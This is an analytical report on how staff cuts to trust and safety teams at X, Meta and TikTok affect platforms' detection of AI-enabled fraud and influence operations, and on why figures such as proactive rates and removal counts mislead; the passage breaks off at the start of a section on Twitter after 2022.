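# How cuts to platform trust and safety teams affect the detection of AI-enabled abuse

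## How platforms find abuse and how detection is measured

Trust and safety is the part of a platform company that writes rules on abuse, detects violations and acts on them. Its staff deal with fraud, harassment, hate speech, child sexual exploitation, terrorist propaganda and networks of fake accounts. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) traces the name back to at least 1999, when the auction site eBay was an early user. It also cites an estimate by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) that more than 100,000 people worldwide work in the field.

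Since late 2022, X, Meta, TikTok and other platforms have cut trust and safety staff. Over the same period, generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video on request) has become a cheap tool for the people those staff worked to stop. AI-enabled abuse is fraud, harassment or manipulation in which AI makes the content, runs the accounts or picks the targets. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a platform still catches such abuse after a cut, and some of the percentages that companies publish most prominently are weak evidence. The reasons have to do with how a platform finds abusive posts and which staff each step depends on.

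### One post, from upload to appeal

A fraudster might use AI to generate the face and voice of a famous cricketer for a short Bengali video recommending an investment scheme that doesn't exist. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, gives a good public account of what happens after a video is uploaded. Meta's descriptions of its own process are broadly similar.

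TikTok runs automated checks on a video before anyone can see it. The simplest check is matching uploads against known material. To find child sexual abuse imagery, the company compares uploads with lists of hashes, the digital fingerprints of known images, which child-protection bodies compile. Similarity detection finds near-copies of other material that TikTok has already removed, and the company checks sound in a similar way against a bank of audio clips.

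Matching software is very good at finding repeats but poor at judging small differences. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates this with three pictures: a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it that includes a computer's menu bar, and a near-identical version in which two changed words make the headline true. A person can see at a glance that the screenshot repeats the misleading headline and the third picture does not. The software deletes the true headline if it is set to match too loosely, and misses the screenshot if it is set too strictly.

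The cricketer video is new, so matching finds nothing. TikTok also looks for Content Credentials, metadata that marks a file as AI-generated, but this helps only if the service that produced the video attached them. Otherwise, detection depends on classifiers, models that score how likely content is to break a given rule. TikTok has separate classifiers for images, sound and text, along with systems that look for bot-like account behaviour. It has also started to use large language models (LLMs), general text models that can apply a written rule to content.

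At Meta, a separate enforcement system uses the classifier's score to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer, a person employed or contracted to decide whether a post, ad or account breaks the rules. Both companies delete automatically only when the score is very high. Rosen (2021), writing as Meta's vice-president of integrity, defended the high threshold in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, arguing that with a lower one the software would make more mistakes against people who are describing or condemning hate speech. Platforms use reviewers for the many posts that are neither near-certain violations nor plainly harmless.

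If the video scores low, it goes live, but the platform has other chances to catch it. TikTok sends videos with many views back for a human check, and viewers can report the video themselves. Meta lets its software settle some reports without human review. A viewer who believes the cricketer has no reason to report the video, so user reports probably work least well against the most convincing fakes.

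Facebook used to review reports in chronological order. By 2020 it had moved to triage, as two Meta directors explained in *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020). Software ranks items by how harmful they are, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to be violations, and reviewers start from the top. The directors said openly that low-severity reports on posts with few viewers would become less likely to get a review. Triage is a sensible way to use a fixed number of reviewer hours, but it means that a shortage of reviewers can leave the lowest-ranked posts unreviewed without causing long delays.

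Language matters as much as rank. Meta's *How review teams work* describes routing content to reviewers by language and subject, and sending hard cases up to specialists. The cricketer video therefore needs someone who understands Bengali and, ideally, investment fraud. Such people can be scarce. Amnesty International's (2022) study of Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar cites an investigation that counted five Burmese speakers moderating for 18 million users in April 2018. A year earlier, Meta staff had told a local activist that they reviewed reports in six hours on average. The activist's organisation tested this and found that most reported posts waited more than 48 hours for review, if they were reviewed at all.

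The reviewer then decides, often within seconds; a typical outsourced moderator reviews hundreds of items a day, according to Blackwell. TikTok can remove the video, keep it out of its recommendation feed, warn the uploader, suspend some of the account's features or ban it. If the uploader appeals, moderators review the case again. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or about 5%, according to figures reported by the news site IT-Online. Uploaders in the EU can also turn to independent dispute bodies, which regulators can certify under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks, report on moderation and open data to researchers. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, takes cases from Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024*.

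Appeals reveal wrongful removals but much less about what the platform missed. Appeals statistics also depend on staffing. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that when COVID-19 reduced its review capacity in 2020, Meta could not always offer an appeal, and that it excluded the resulting complaints from its appeals figures until early 2022. A lower appeals count in those years therefore does not necessarily mean that Meta made fewer mistakes.

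### The staff who never touch the queue

Most people who work in trust and safety are not content moderators, according to *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026), which draws on interviews with 47 current and former professionals. A headcount that combines all roles therefore doesn't show whether a platform lost investigators or reviewers, and those losses do different damage.

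Investigators start from a lead, while moderators work through a queue. Teaching slides from the Trust and Safety Teaching Consortium describe moderators as detecting, labelling and removing content, and investigators as digging into past and present behaviour to uncover networks. Investigators mainly look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. One Iranian operation in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) used "creator" personas, such as fake political scientists, and a second tier of accounts to amplify them. Many posts in a network like that would pass individual review, because the coordination is what breaks the rules and a reviewer looking at a single post cannot see it. Meta took this network down before it had built a real audience.

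This work produces lists of operations, such as the case studies in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which covers campaigns from Russia, Iran, Israel, France and several other countries and includes technical indicators that other companies' security teams can use. If a platform lays off its investigators, no backlog builds up, and the networks they would have found never enter the statistics. Layoffs can also weaken the platform's rules, because investigators often see new threats first and propose the rule changes to address them, as TSPA's *Opportunities & Challenges* observes.

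Engineers and data scientists keep the detection tools current. At TikTok, specialists in particular harms and countries investigate new kinds of abuse, add keywords and rules, and revise old ones. Policy staff write the definitions that people and software apply. After these people leave, the classifiers can still detect the kinds of abuse they were built for, but detection will probably worsen gradually as abuse changes.

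Each decision a reviewer makes about a post also becomes a label, an example from which a classifier can learn. Meta uses every reviewer decision this way. When a classifier is new and its predictions are uncertain, people make the final decision, and its accuracy improves over thousands of these decisions. Fewer reviewers produce fewer new labels, and the shortage would hurt detection most for new kinds of abuse, which have no existing labels.

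Meta can fairly respond, in part, that reviewers under the old system spent much of their time on trivial or plainly harmless reports. Those decisions added little to the software's training, so a smaller number of well-chosen cases might train it better. The practitioners in Blackwell's workshops said that models reliably detect only content that people broadly agree about, however many labels are used to train them. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a plan for AI to do most enforcement, but keeps people in charge of writing policy, training and testing the models, and making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

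### What generative AI changes for the abuser

The process above relies on assumptions about how much work abuse takes, and generative AI weakens several of them. The fraudster behind the cricketer video would once have needed an actor, an editor and a translator. Now that those costs are close to zero, it is worth running campaigns that bring in very little per victim and aiming them at smaller groups.

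For detection, variety may matter more than cost. Matching takes little work because abusers reuse material, so once a platform removes one copy, software can find the others. A fraudster who generates a thousand versions, each with different wording, backgrounds and celebrities, removes much of that advantage. A classifier then has to score each version separately, and a person has to review the doubtful ones.

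Facebook employees wrote in an internal document, apparently from 2021, that much anti-Muslim content in India was never flagged because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, according to TechCentral. Exploiting such a gap at scale once required people who could write the language, but AI can now generate the text from a prompt. Meta says its newer AI detection systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. Those figures don't measure how well the systems work in each language.

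Abusers can also adapt faster than a classifier that learns from human decisions. They can post several variants in the morning, see which survive, and make more of those in the afternoon, but the classifier can't learn from those variants until people have reviewed them.

These arguments are about what AI makes possible, and the size of each effect will differ between fraud, harassment and influence campaigns. Meta describes a Pakistani network that used AI to identify targets, write in several languages and generate photorealistic video, and a Russian one that passed off AI-generated content as grassroots African news. These cases show that abusers use the tools, but they can't be used to estimate how many operations went undetected, because they include only those Meta caught.

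### Four measures and what they divide by

Platforms and researchers describe detection with four similar-sounding ratios. The last column of this table shows the source of most of the confusion about them.

| Measure | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Violating items that the system catches | All violating items |
| Precision | Items acted on that really were violations | All items acted on |
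| Prevalence | Views of violating content (estimated) | All views of content |
| Proactive rate | Items acted on that the platform found before any user reported them | All items acted on |

For example, users might publish 1,000 posts that break a platform's rule. The platform finds and acts on 99 of them itself, then acts on 1 more after a user report. Its proactive rate is 99%, because it found 99 of the 100 posts it acted on without a report. Its recall is 10%, because it acted on 100 of the 1,000 posts that broke the rule. The proactive rate doesn't count the other 900 posts, which are still up.

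If a bigger team had read user reports properly a year earlier and acted on 51 of them, on top of the same 99, the proactive rate would have been 99 out of 150, or 66%, and recall would have been 15%. Losing the people who read reports would then have raised the platform's proactive rate from 66% to 99% and cut its recall by a third. TikTok's global proactive rate rose from 99.1% in the last quarter of 2025 to 99.3% in the next; the second figure is from ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos* (2026). Either better software or less attention to reports would produce a rise like that.

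Facebook is a real example, with an even wider gap. In October 2020 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that the company had proactively identified about 94% of the hate speech it took down. According to an internal document from around July 2019, disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, the company acted on about 2% of all hate speech. Amnesty International, which compared the two figures, called the testimony a serious mischaracterisation but accepted that both could be right because they measure different things. Kissane reports in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* that an internal study put the action rate for Afghanistan at 0.23%.

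Meta does not really dispute the point about the measure. By 2021 its proactive rate for hate speech had passed 97%, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure, but Rosen still conceded that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta's *Proactive rate* lists further limitations. If spammers post the same malicious link ten million times and the software catches it first, the rate rises temporarily with no change in detection. If a user reports a Page and the reviewer finds a bad post within it, that post counts as proactive. Better reporting tools can lower the rate. Yet a headline in Meta's *How technology detects violations* says that its technology finds more than 90% of the content "we action" before anyone reports it, which readers can mistake for recall if they overlook the words "we action".

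Rosen preferred to measure prevalence, which was then about 0.05% for hate speech, or five in every 10,000 views. Prevalence is better for this purpose because Meta estimates it from a sample of views that people label as violating or not, so it includes posts that the company missed. It also reflects demotion, which removal figures ignore. However, it doesn't measure recall. If violating posts would draw 0.06% of views without enforcement, a prevalence of 0.05% means that enforcement prevents one in six of those views.

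The prevalence measure also has blind spots where AI-enabled abuse is likely to occur. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that it leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, where a fraudster can carry out an entire scam. It also weights content by views, so a fake nude of a pupil seen by thirty classmates adds thirty views to a total in the billions. For rare violations Meta can give only an upper limit, and the true figure could double below that limit without anyone noticing. The results also depend on how reviewers label content. In late 2025 the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise by about half, which Meta attributed to a change in how it trained its reviewers. Meta is now introducing AI into this measurement too, which should make it cheaper, but an auditor would want to know whether the measurement model shares the weaknesses of the enforcement models.

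Platforms need human reviewers partly because a classifier can have low precision, meaning that many of the posts it flags don't violate a rule. Suppose 3,000 of 1,000,000 posts violate a rule, and a classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable posts. It would flag 2,700 violating posts and 9,970 acceptable ones, for a precision of about 21%.

| | Violating | Not violating | Total |
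|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,700 | 9,970 | 12,670 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 987,030 | 987,330 |
| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 12,670 flagged posts, only 2,700 are violations, a precision of about 21%. Even a decent classifier can have precision this low when innocent posts outnumber violating ones by more than 300 to one, because the 1% of innocent posts it wrongly flags outnumber the violations it catches.

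With enough reviewers this does little harm, because people look at all 12,670 posts, clear the innocent ones and remove the rest. Without them, the platform can delete everything the classifier flags, making nearly four wrongful removals for each correct one, or it can require a higher score before it acts. Suppose the stricter setting wrongly flags only 0.05% of innocent posts but catches only half of the violating ones. The platform then removes 1,500 violating posts and about 500 innocent ones, a precision of 75%, but its missed violations rise from 300 to 1,500. The classifier is the same, but recall falls from 90% to 50% because no one is left to check the doubtful cases. A good precision figure, such as the 91% or so that Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives for Facebook, is evidence about wrongful removals, and a platform can improve it by acting only on easy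 cases.

Removal counts are no more reliable than the proactive rate. If generative AI triples the number of violating posts from 1,000 to 3,000 while a staffing cut halves recall from 10% to 5%, removals rise from 100 to 150. The platform can announce a 50% increase in enforcement even though the number of posts it misses has risen from 900 to 2,850. A fall in removals is just as ambiguous, because it can result from a decision about what to look for. Facebook's removals for hateful content fell to their lowest level since 2018 after Meta limited proactive enforcement to its most serious rules, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

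Recall, measured the same way before and after a cut, could show that detection survived it, which a high proactive rate or a rising removal count cannot. Meta's regular enforcement figures do not include recall, perhaps partly because it is expensive to find the violations that the system missed. If 0.3% of posts are violations, as in the example above, a random sample of 10,000 posts contains about 30 of them, and a recall of 90% measured on 30 posts has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 violating posts from each period, which at that rate means labelling about 65,000 posts before the cut and another 65,000 after it. Sampling more heavily where violations are common, as Meta does for some of its prevalence estimates, can reduce this number.

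## Establishing what was cut

Most outsiders never see recall figures from before and after a cut. They start from a news report of how many jobs were cut. To work out how much capacity was lost, they need to know which roles that number covers, who employed the workers, which languages they read, and whether their work stopped, moved elsewhere or passed to software. X is the best-documented case because a regulator made the company answer some of these questions.

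### X before and after the takeover

In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent X (then Twitter) a legal notice that included questions about staffing. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the company's answers for 27 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk's takeover, and for 31 May 2023.

| Staff worldwide | 27 Oct 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Jobs lost | Change |
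|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, employed and contracted | 4,062 | 2,849 | 1,213 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | 224 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | 56 | −52% |
| Contracted moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | 308 | −12% |

The 30% in the first row, which is the obvious figure to quote, is an average over groups of very different sizes. Contracted moderators made up 64% of the total, and X kept most of them, which held the average down. Engineers made up only 7%. If X had also dismissed its last 55 safety engineers, the average would have risen only from 30% to 31%.

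Losing engineers can affect every post the software scores, while losing a moderator affects only the posts that person would have reviewed. X could still argue that 55 engineers were enough, perhaps because the old team spent much of its time on projects that did little for detection. An auditor can't tell from headcounts whether that is true, but can use them to decide where to look first.

If the 4,062 includes all the moderators and engineers, then the number of people doing other safety work fell by 59%, from 1,063 on the first date to 438 on the second. That fall accounts for just over half of all the jobs lost. eSafety's summary has no row for these people. They may have been investigators, policy writers, data scientists or managers, and an auditor would want to know which.

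That calculation depends on X having counted its staff consistently, and its regional figures give reason to doubt that it did. X reported 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region, including contractors, but 2,053 moderators in the same region. The regional staff total must leave out most of the contracted moderators, so the global total may be incomplete too. eSafety also found that X's response did not comply with the notice, and X supplied some of the missing information only after the deadline. Figures that a company gives under legal compulsion are usually better than press estimates, but they still need to be checked for consistency.

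Staffing figures can also mislead when they describe a team that never existed. X reported no staff dedicated to hateful conduct on either date, a change of 0%. A broader team handled hateful conduct along with other subjects, so the 0% figure doesn't measure how much of that work continued.

Life After Hate, a US group that works against violent extremism, describes the same layoffs as a much larger cut, from around 230 people to around 20, or 91%. Yoel Roth, who ran trust and safety at Twitter until November 2022, told Poynter (2023) that the people who write the rules are a tiny fraction of those who do the work. A fuller count adds product managers, engineers, designers, researchers and operations staff, and contracted moderators bring the total into the thousands. The figure of 230 probably covers a core in-house team, in which case 91% and 30% can both be accurate.

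In seven months, X therefore lost four-fifths of its safety engineers, half of its employed moderators, about an eighth of its contracted moderators and probably more than half of its other safety staff. The languages these staff worked in are unknown, because eSafety's table breaks the figures down only by region. X's median response time to reports of hateful tweets rose by a fifth after the takeover, but much else at the company also changed in those months.

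### Company totals and contractors

Few other platforms have had to give figures this detailed, so people often cite company-wide totals instead. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* cites more than 40,000 layoffs across Meta, X and Google, including 21,000 at Meta. Those totals include people who had no part in safety work. The paper also mentions that Meta dissolved a tool that let outside fact-checkers add comments to articles, which is better evidence of lost capacity than the 21,000 layoffs.

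Meta's own total isn't much more useful. In early 2023 a spokesperson said that more than 40,000 people worked on "safety and security", including 15,000 content reviewers, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink trust and safety teams*. Two years and many layoffs later, Blackwell still cited 40,000 as Meta's figure. Either the company replaced nearly everyone it lost, or the number is too round and loosely defined to reflect a cut. The 15,000 figure is a better baseline because it counts people in a single job.

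Google's best-known cut was to Jigsaw, a unit that builds tools against hate speech and disinformation. Life After Hate reports that Google cut Jigsaw's staff by at least a third. This may have hurt the people who use Jigsaw's tools, but it did not directly remove any YouTube reviewers.

A platform can lose thousands of contracted reviewers without laying anyone off, so a count of its layoffs would miss them. In early 2023 the outsourcing company Sama, Meta's longtime moderation partner in Africa, stopped offering content review, and Meta said it was working with other partners to keep its review capacity intact. In 2025 the Canadian company Telus cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona, citing the end of its contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). If all of those workers were the kind of reviewer Meta counted in 2023,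 the cut was equal to about 14% of the 15,000 reviewers in that count.

Whether Meta lost that capacity depends on where the work went. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that the platforms are turning to AI and moving some activity to lower-cost countries. More than half of the Barcelona workers had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin, so the site evidently had speakers of several languages. An auditor could ask Meta which languages the workers covered and who reviews content in those languages now.

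### TikTok's jobs: lost, moved or replaced

On 1 July 2026 TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, according to Israel. Eurofound, the EU agency that keeps a database of large restructurings, lists what appears to be the same announcement as around 300 jobs. The figures differ because TikTok also planned to create about 320 new jobs, leaving a net loss of about 300, as The Irish Times reported in *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

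The net figure accurately reflects the change in payroll, but it may understate how much detection suffers. If the new posts need different skills, the platform loses the experience of up to 667 people, at least until their successors learn the work. Eurofound records that most of the affected roles were in trust and safety, and that others were in AI data services and operations. The Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok* reports that TikTok also planned to move quality assurance to other regional hubs. Quality assurance staff typically recheck reviewers' decisions, so a badly managed move could let errors build up unnoticed.

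Data-CWU, the local tech workers' union, said in an open letter that the jobs at risk included people who write TikTok's rules, experts in particular languages and markets, and specialists in child sexual abuse, violent extremism and self-harm. The Dublin teams cover Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. A union fighting redundancies will stress the most alarming roles, but TikTok could confirm or correct the list by publishing the affected job titles.

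Comparing the percentages reported for successive layoffs can reveal job losses that no one announced. In March 2025 TikTok notified the Irish government that about 300 jobs were at risk, roughly 10% of a workforce of almost 3,000, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025). Israel gives the 667 jobs of July 2026 as 40% of TikTok's Irish staff, which implies a workforce of about 1,670. On those figures, some 1,300 jobs had gone in 16 months, and the announced round explains 300 of them. Unions accused TikTok of dismissing people in smaller, "quiet" batches. Those dismissals and departures that TikTok didn't replace might explain part of the rest. The two percentages may also be based on different definitions of staff. TikTok told its Dublin employees about another round in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok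 plans lay-offs* (2026).

Counts for London also differ. Israel writes that TikTok dismissed 300 moderation staff there in August 2025, while TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, which publishes an open letter, refers to more than 400 proposed job cuts. Proposals often shrink during consultation, so an early union figure and a later press figure can both be accurate.

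TikTok has given much the same reason for each round of cuts. In October 2024 it told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that UK cuts would strengthen its "global operating model for content moderation", and that it expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety that year (*TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). In 2025 it told The Independent that it was concentrating operations in fewer locations. In July 2026 it spoke of centralising staff in key hubs and did not attribute the layoffs to AI (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026).

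If that explanation is accurate, some of the capacity moved rather than disappeared. MKFM's *'We wouldn't let our children on the app'* reports that John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union called the London cuts a "sham redundancy", arguing that TikTok was sending the jobs to a third-party company whose staff would be new to the work. Both accounts could be true, since a company can centralise its own offices and outsource at the same time. Headcounts by office, employer and language from before and after the move would show how much of each happened.

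TikTok also told TBIJ that automated technology removed 80% of violating content, and by the second quarter of 2026 it credited automated detection with more than 97% of the 188 million videos it removed, as Elton reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Like the proactive rate, these are shares of what TikTok removed. The $2 billion is hard to interpret too, because money spent on software or legal compliance would count towards it.

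### Meta's layoffs of 2026

Meta's largest recent cut began as a plan for a much larger one. Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes the plan, Project OT (Organisation Transformation), which Meta's leaders drew up at a retreat in January. Smaller teams would supervise AI as it did much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% in two waves, in May and November.

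Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, on 20 May and moved another 7,000 into AI roles that week, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). The night before the layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second wave. Internal data had suggested that AI agents were producing far more code but few extra features, although Reuters could not establish why he changed course. Meta confirmed that the project existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority areas such as producing training data.

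None of these numbers separates out safety staff. The 60% was a scenario for many teams, so it would be wrong to quote it as a cut to content moderation. Meta did also plan to give AI 90% of its content review, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The transfers deserve as much attention as the layoffs, because a safety engineer who moves to a team producing training data no longer maintains detection tools but doesn't appear in any layoff count.

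The closest thing to a figure for moderation cuts comes from employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which one told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that "skeleton teams" now ran Meta's moderation and that some had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) misreports this as teams having half or two-thirds of their staff left. For a team of 30 that had lost two-thirds of its staff, the error would turn 10 remaining people into 20. The employee's account covers only some teams and doesn't identify them. Meta disputes that its moderation is broken and says its newer AI systems make fewer mistakes than human reviewers.

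The table lists the main cuts after the takeover of X, with what each figure counts.

| Date | Cut | Reported size | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Meta | 21,000 | Whole company | Shorenstein Center |
| Early 2023 | Google's Jigsaw | At least a third | One unit that builds tools | Life After Hate |
| February 2025 | TikTok, Singapore | At least 12 | Staff let go in a restructuring | The Straits Times |
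| March 2025 | TikTok, Dublin | About 300 | Jobs at risk, reportedly in trust and safety | Eurofound |
| 2025 | Telus, Barcelona | 2,062 | A Meta contractor's staff | The Straits Times |
| Mid-2025 | TikTok, Netherlands and Germany | 300 and 150 | Moderation teams | Israel |
| August 2025 | TikTok, London | 300, or over 400 | Moderation staff; proposed trust and safety cuts | Israel; TUC |
| May 2026 | Meta | About 8,000 | Whole company | Stan |
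| July 2026 | TikTok, Dublin | 667, or about 300 net | Mostly trust and safety | Israel; The Irish Times |

Adding up the third column would produce a large but meaningless total. TikTok's July 2026 round of cuts also reached Malaysia and Indonesia, where the type of job matters too. The figure of more than 450 from Indonesia refers to staff in the technology unit of TikTok's shopping business, not to TikTok's moderators.

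### Counting languages

Article 42 of the DSA requires very large platforms to publish, twice a year, the number of people who moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and linguistic expertise. Outsiders can therefore compare consecutive reports from before and after a cut to see which of these languages lost moderators.

In May 2024, the European Commission found that X had cut its moderators by almost 20% since X's previous report and reduced its coverage of EU languages from 11 to 7. The overall percentage understates the loss for the other four languages, which no longer had any moderators. Posts in those languages would then depend on software or on a reviewer reading a machine translation.

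Adding up these counts may overstate the workforce, because a moderator who works in both French and German can appear under both languages. The counts also don't show how many hours each person spends on a language, or whether anyone is on duty when a fraud campaign starts on a Saturday night. A fair comparison between languages also depends on the volume of posts in each, since ten moderators may be enough for Maltese but too few for Polish. The reporting duty covers only official EU languages, so the counts would not reveal the loss of every Bengali or Burmese reviewer.

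### What the numbers leave out

A headcount does not distinguish a specialist with ten years' experience from a contractor in their first week. The best evidence on what headcounts miss comes from interviews. For *The end of trust and safety?*, Moran and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about the recent upheaval in their field. The practitioners described layoffs, reorganised teams and narrower remits, and blamed much of this on political pressure and changing executive priorities. Moran and colleagues conclude that the professional structures that moderation relies on are weakening.

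Shulruff and Menking, who summarise the study, add that its 20 interviewees, who worked in gaming, marketplaces and AI, found it hard to apply the wording of policies to real cases and depended heavily on other teams. Both difficulties help explain why a cut can do more damage than its size suggests. People who have handled many difficult cases know how to apply a rule to situations its author did not foresee, and much of that knowledge may not be written down. A team that keeps all its staff can also work less well because colleagues it relied on in other teams have gone. One Meta employee told the *Guardian* that they had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that those teams no longer existed. Repeated rounds of cuts probably make this worse, and *3. Working Conditions*, which also draws on research interviews, reports that successive layoffs break team cohesion.

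Some of the people Moran and colleagues interviewed spoke bluntly about companies' motives. One suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections, according to *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025). This was an informed guess by someone with a stake in the answer. Moran and colleagues' study did not measure detection, and its findings may not fully apply to X, Meta or TikTok because the interviewees came from other parts of the industry.

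Shulruff and Menking's interviews suggest that lost expertise is slow to replace. Almost three-quarters of their interviewees had at least ten years' experience. The field requires no particular degree or licence, and people enter it from political science, social work, computer science and law, so employers can't identify good replacements from formal qualifications alone. All but two of the interviewees still worked in trust and safety or a closely related field, so the study provides little evidence about people who left the field altogether, whose knowledge is the hardest for a platform to recover.

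Rehiring doesn't necessarily restore what a platform lost. According to Anchor Change's *The State of Online Safety in Social Media*, one in five new trust and safety roles in 2025 was in policy and compliance, and many of these went to compliance professionals rather than long-time practitioners. Laws such as the DSA create a need for such people, but Jackson relays a warning that companies treating trust and safety as a compliance function will favour the problems they can measure over harder ones. If a platform replaced ten investigators with ten compliance officers, its trust and safety headcount would not show the loss.

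## Separating the effect of cuts from other changes

Even when an auditor knows which reviewers, engineers or investigators a platform lost, comparing the amount of abuse before and after the cut rarely shows how the cut affected detection. How much abuse users see depends on how much abusers post, what the rules forbid and how much of the forbidden material the platform catches. A company that lays off safety staff often changes its rules and software in the same few months, and abusers get better tools whatever the company does.

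The cleanest evidence dates from spring 2020, when platforms lost reviewers for a reason that had nothing to do with abuse, costs or politics.

### The lockdown of spring 2020

Facebook, Google and Twitter sent their reviewers home in mid-March 2020 and let software do much of their work, according to Digitális Szabadság's *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (2020), a repost of a Politico article. Platforms that are short of reviewers usually have to choose between missing more violations and removing more innocent videos. YouTube chose to remove more, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), and knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

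YouTube removed 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, up from 6.1 million in the first (Tubefilter, 2020). Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Uploaders appealed 325,000 removals, up from 166,000, and YouTube reinstated about 50% of the appealed videos, up from 25%.

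Uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, so the doubling of their success rate is good evidence that precision fell. It doesn't show how far, because people who appeal are not a random sample, and YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties against the uploader's channel) for removals that no person had checked, which gave uploaders less reason to appeal. Recall may well have risen. If users uploaded about as many violating videos as before, YouTube very probably caught more of them, since it removed almost twice as many videos overall. For one quarter, YouTube may have detected more abuse with far fewer reviewers, while also removing more videos that broke no rule.

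Facebook's results differed sharply by type of abuse. The table combines figures from two reports by Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, and from the data sheet accompanying the August report, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020).

| Posts acted on, 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
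|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Rosen said Facebook acted on less suicide and child exploitation content because it lacked reviewers. The company relied heavily on people to judge this material, and its software used their decisions to find identical and near-identical copies. With fewer reviewers, Facebook therefore missed later copies as well as original posts. Executives explained in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that reviewers couldn't do this work at home because the images are so graphic.

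Facebook's action on hate speech more than doubled after it sent reviewers home, but this was because the company had been extending its automatic detection in several languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. Someone who knew only the hate speech figures could wrongly conclude that sending reviewers home caused the increase.

Even drops in enforcement counts are hard to interpret. Facebook acted on 5 million suicide and self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). The larger drop came in the first quarter, when reviewers were at work for all but about the last two weeks. Meta later found that it had filed some of the missing posts under violent and graphic content, so part of the decline was a labelling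 error. The recovery is also ambiguous, because Facebook regained some review capacity only in early September and had by then also widened its rule on graphic suicide content.

The loss of reviewers also damaged the measurements that could have revealed its effects. Besides restricting appeals, Facebook did not calculate the prevalence of nudity or violent content that spring, because it prioritized removing content over measuring it. A platform that has just laid off staff could easily make the same choice, so an auditor should check early whether it still samples and labels content to measure prevalence.

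The lockdown is good evidence that losing reviewers does the most damage where software depends on people, but the size of the falls is a poor guide to the effect of a layoff today. Detection software is much better than it was in 2020, and a company planning a cut has months to prepare, while Facebook had days. On the other hand, most of the reviewers in 2020 were expected to return, unlike laid-off staff. The digital rights group EFF (2026) warned at the time that emergency automation might outlast the emergency, and now describes automation as a permanent feature of moderation.

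### Twitter after October 2022

Twitter lost 80% of its safety engineers in seven months, and the staff did not come back. Over the same period, its new owner also changed the rules, the subscription system and the treatment of banned users.

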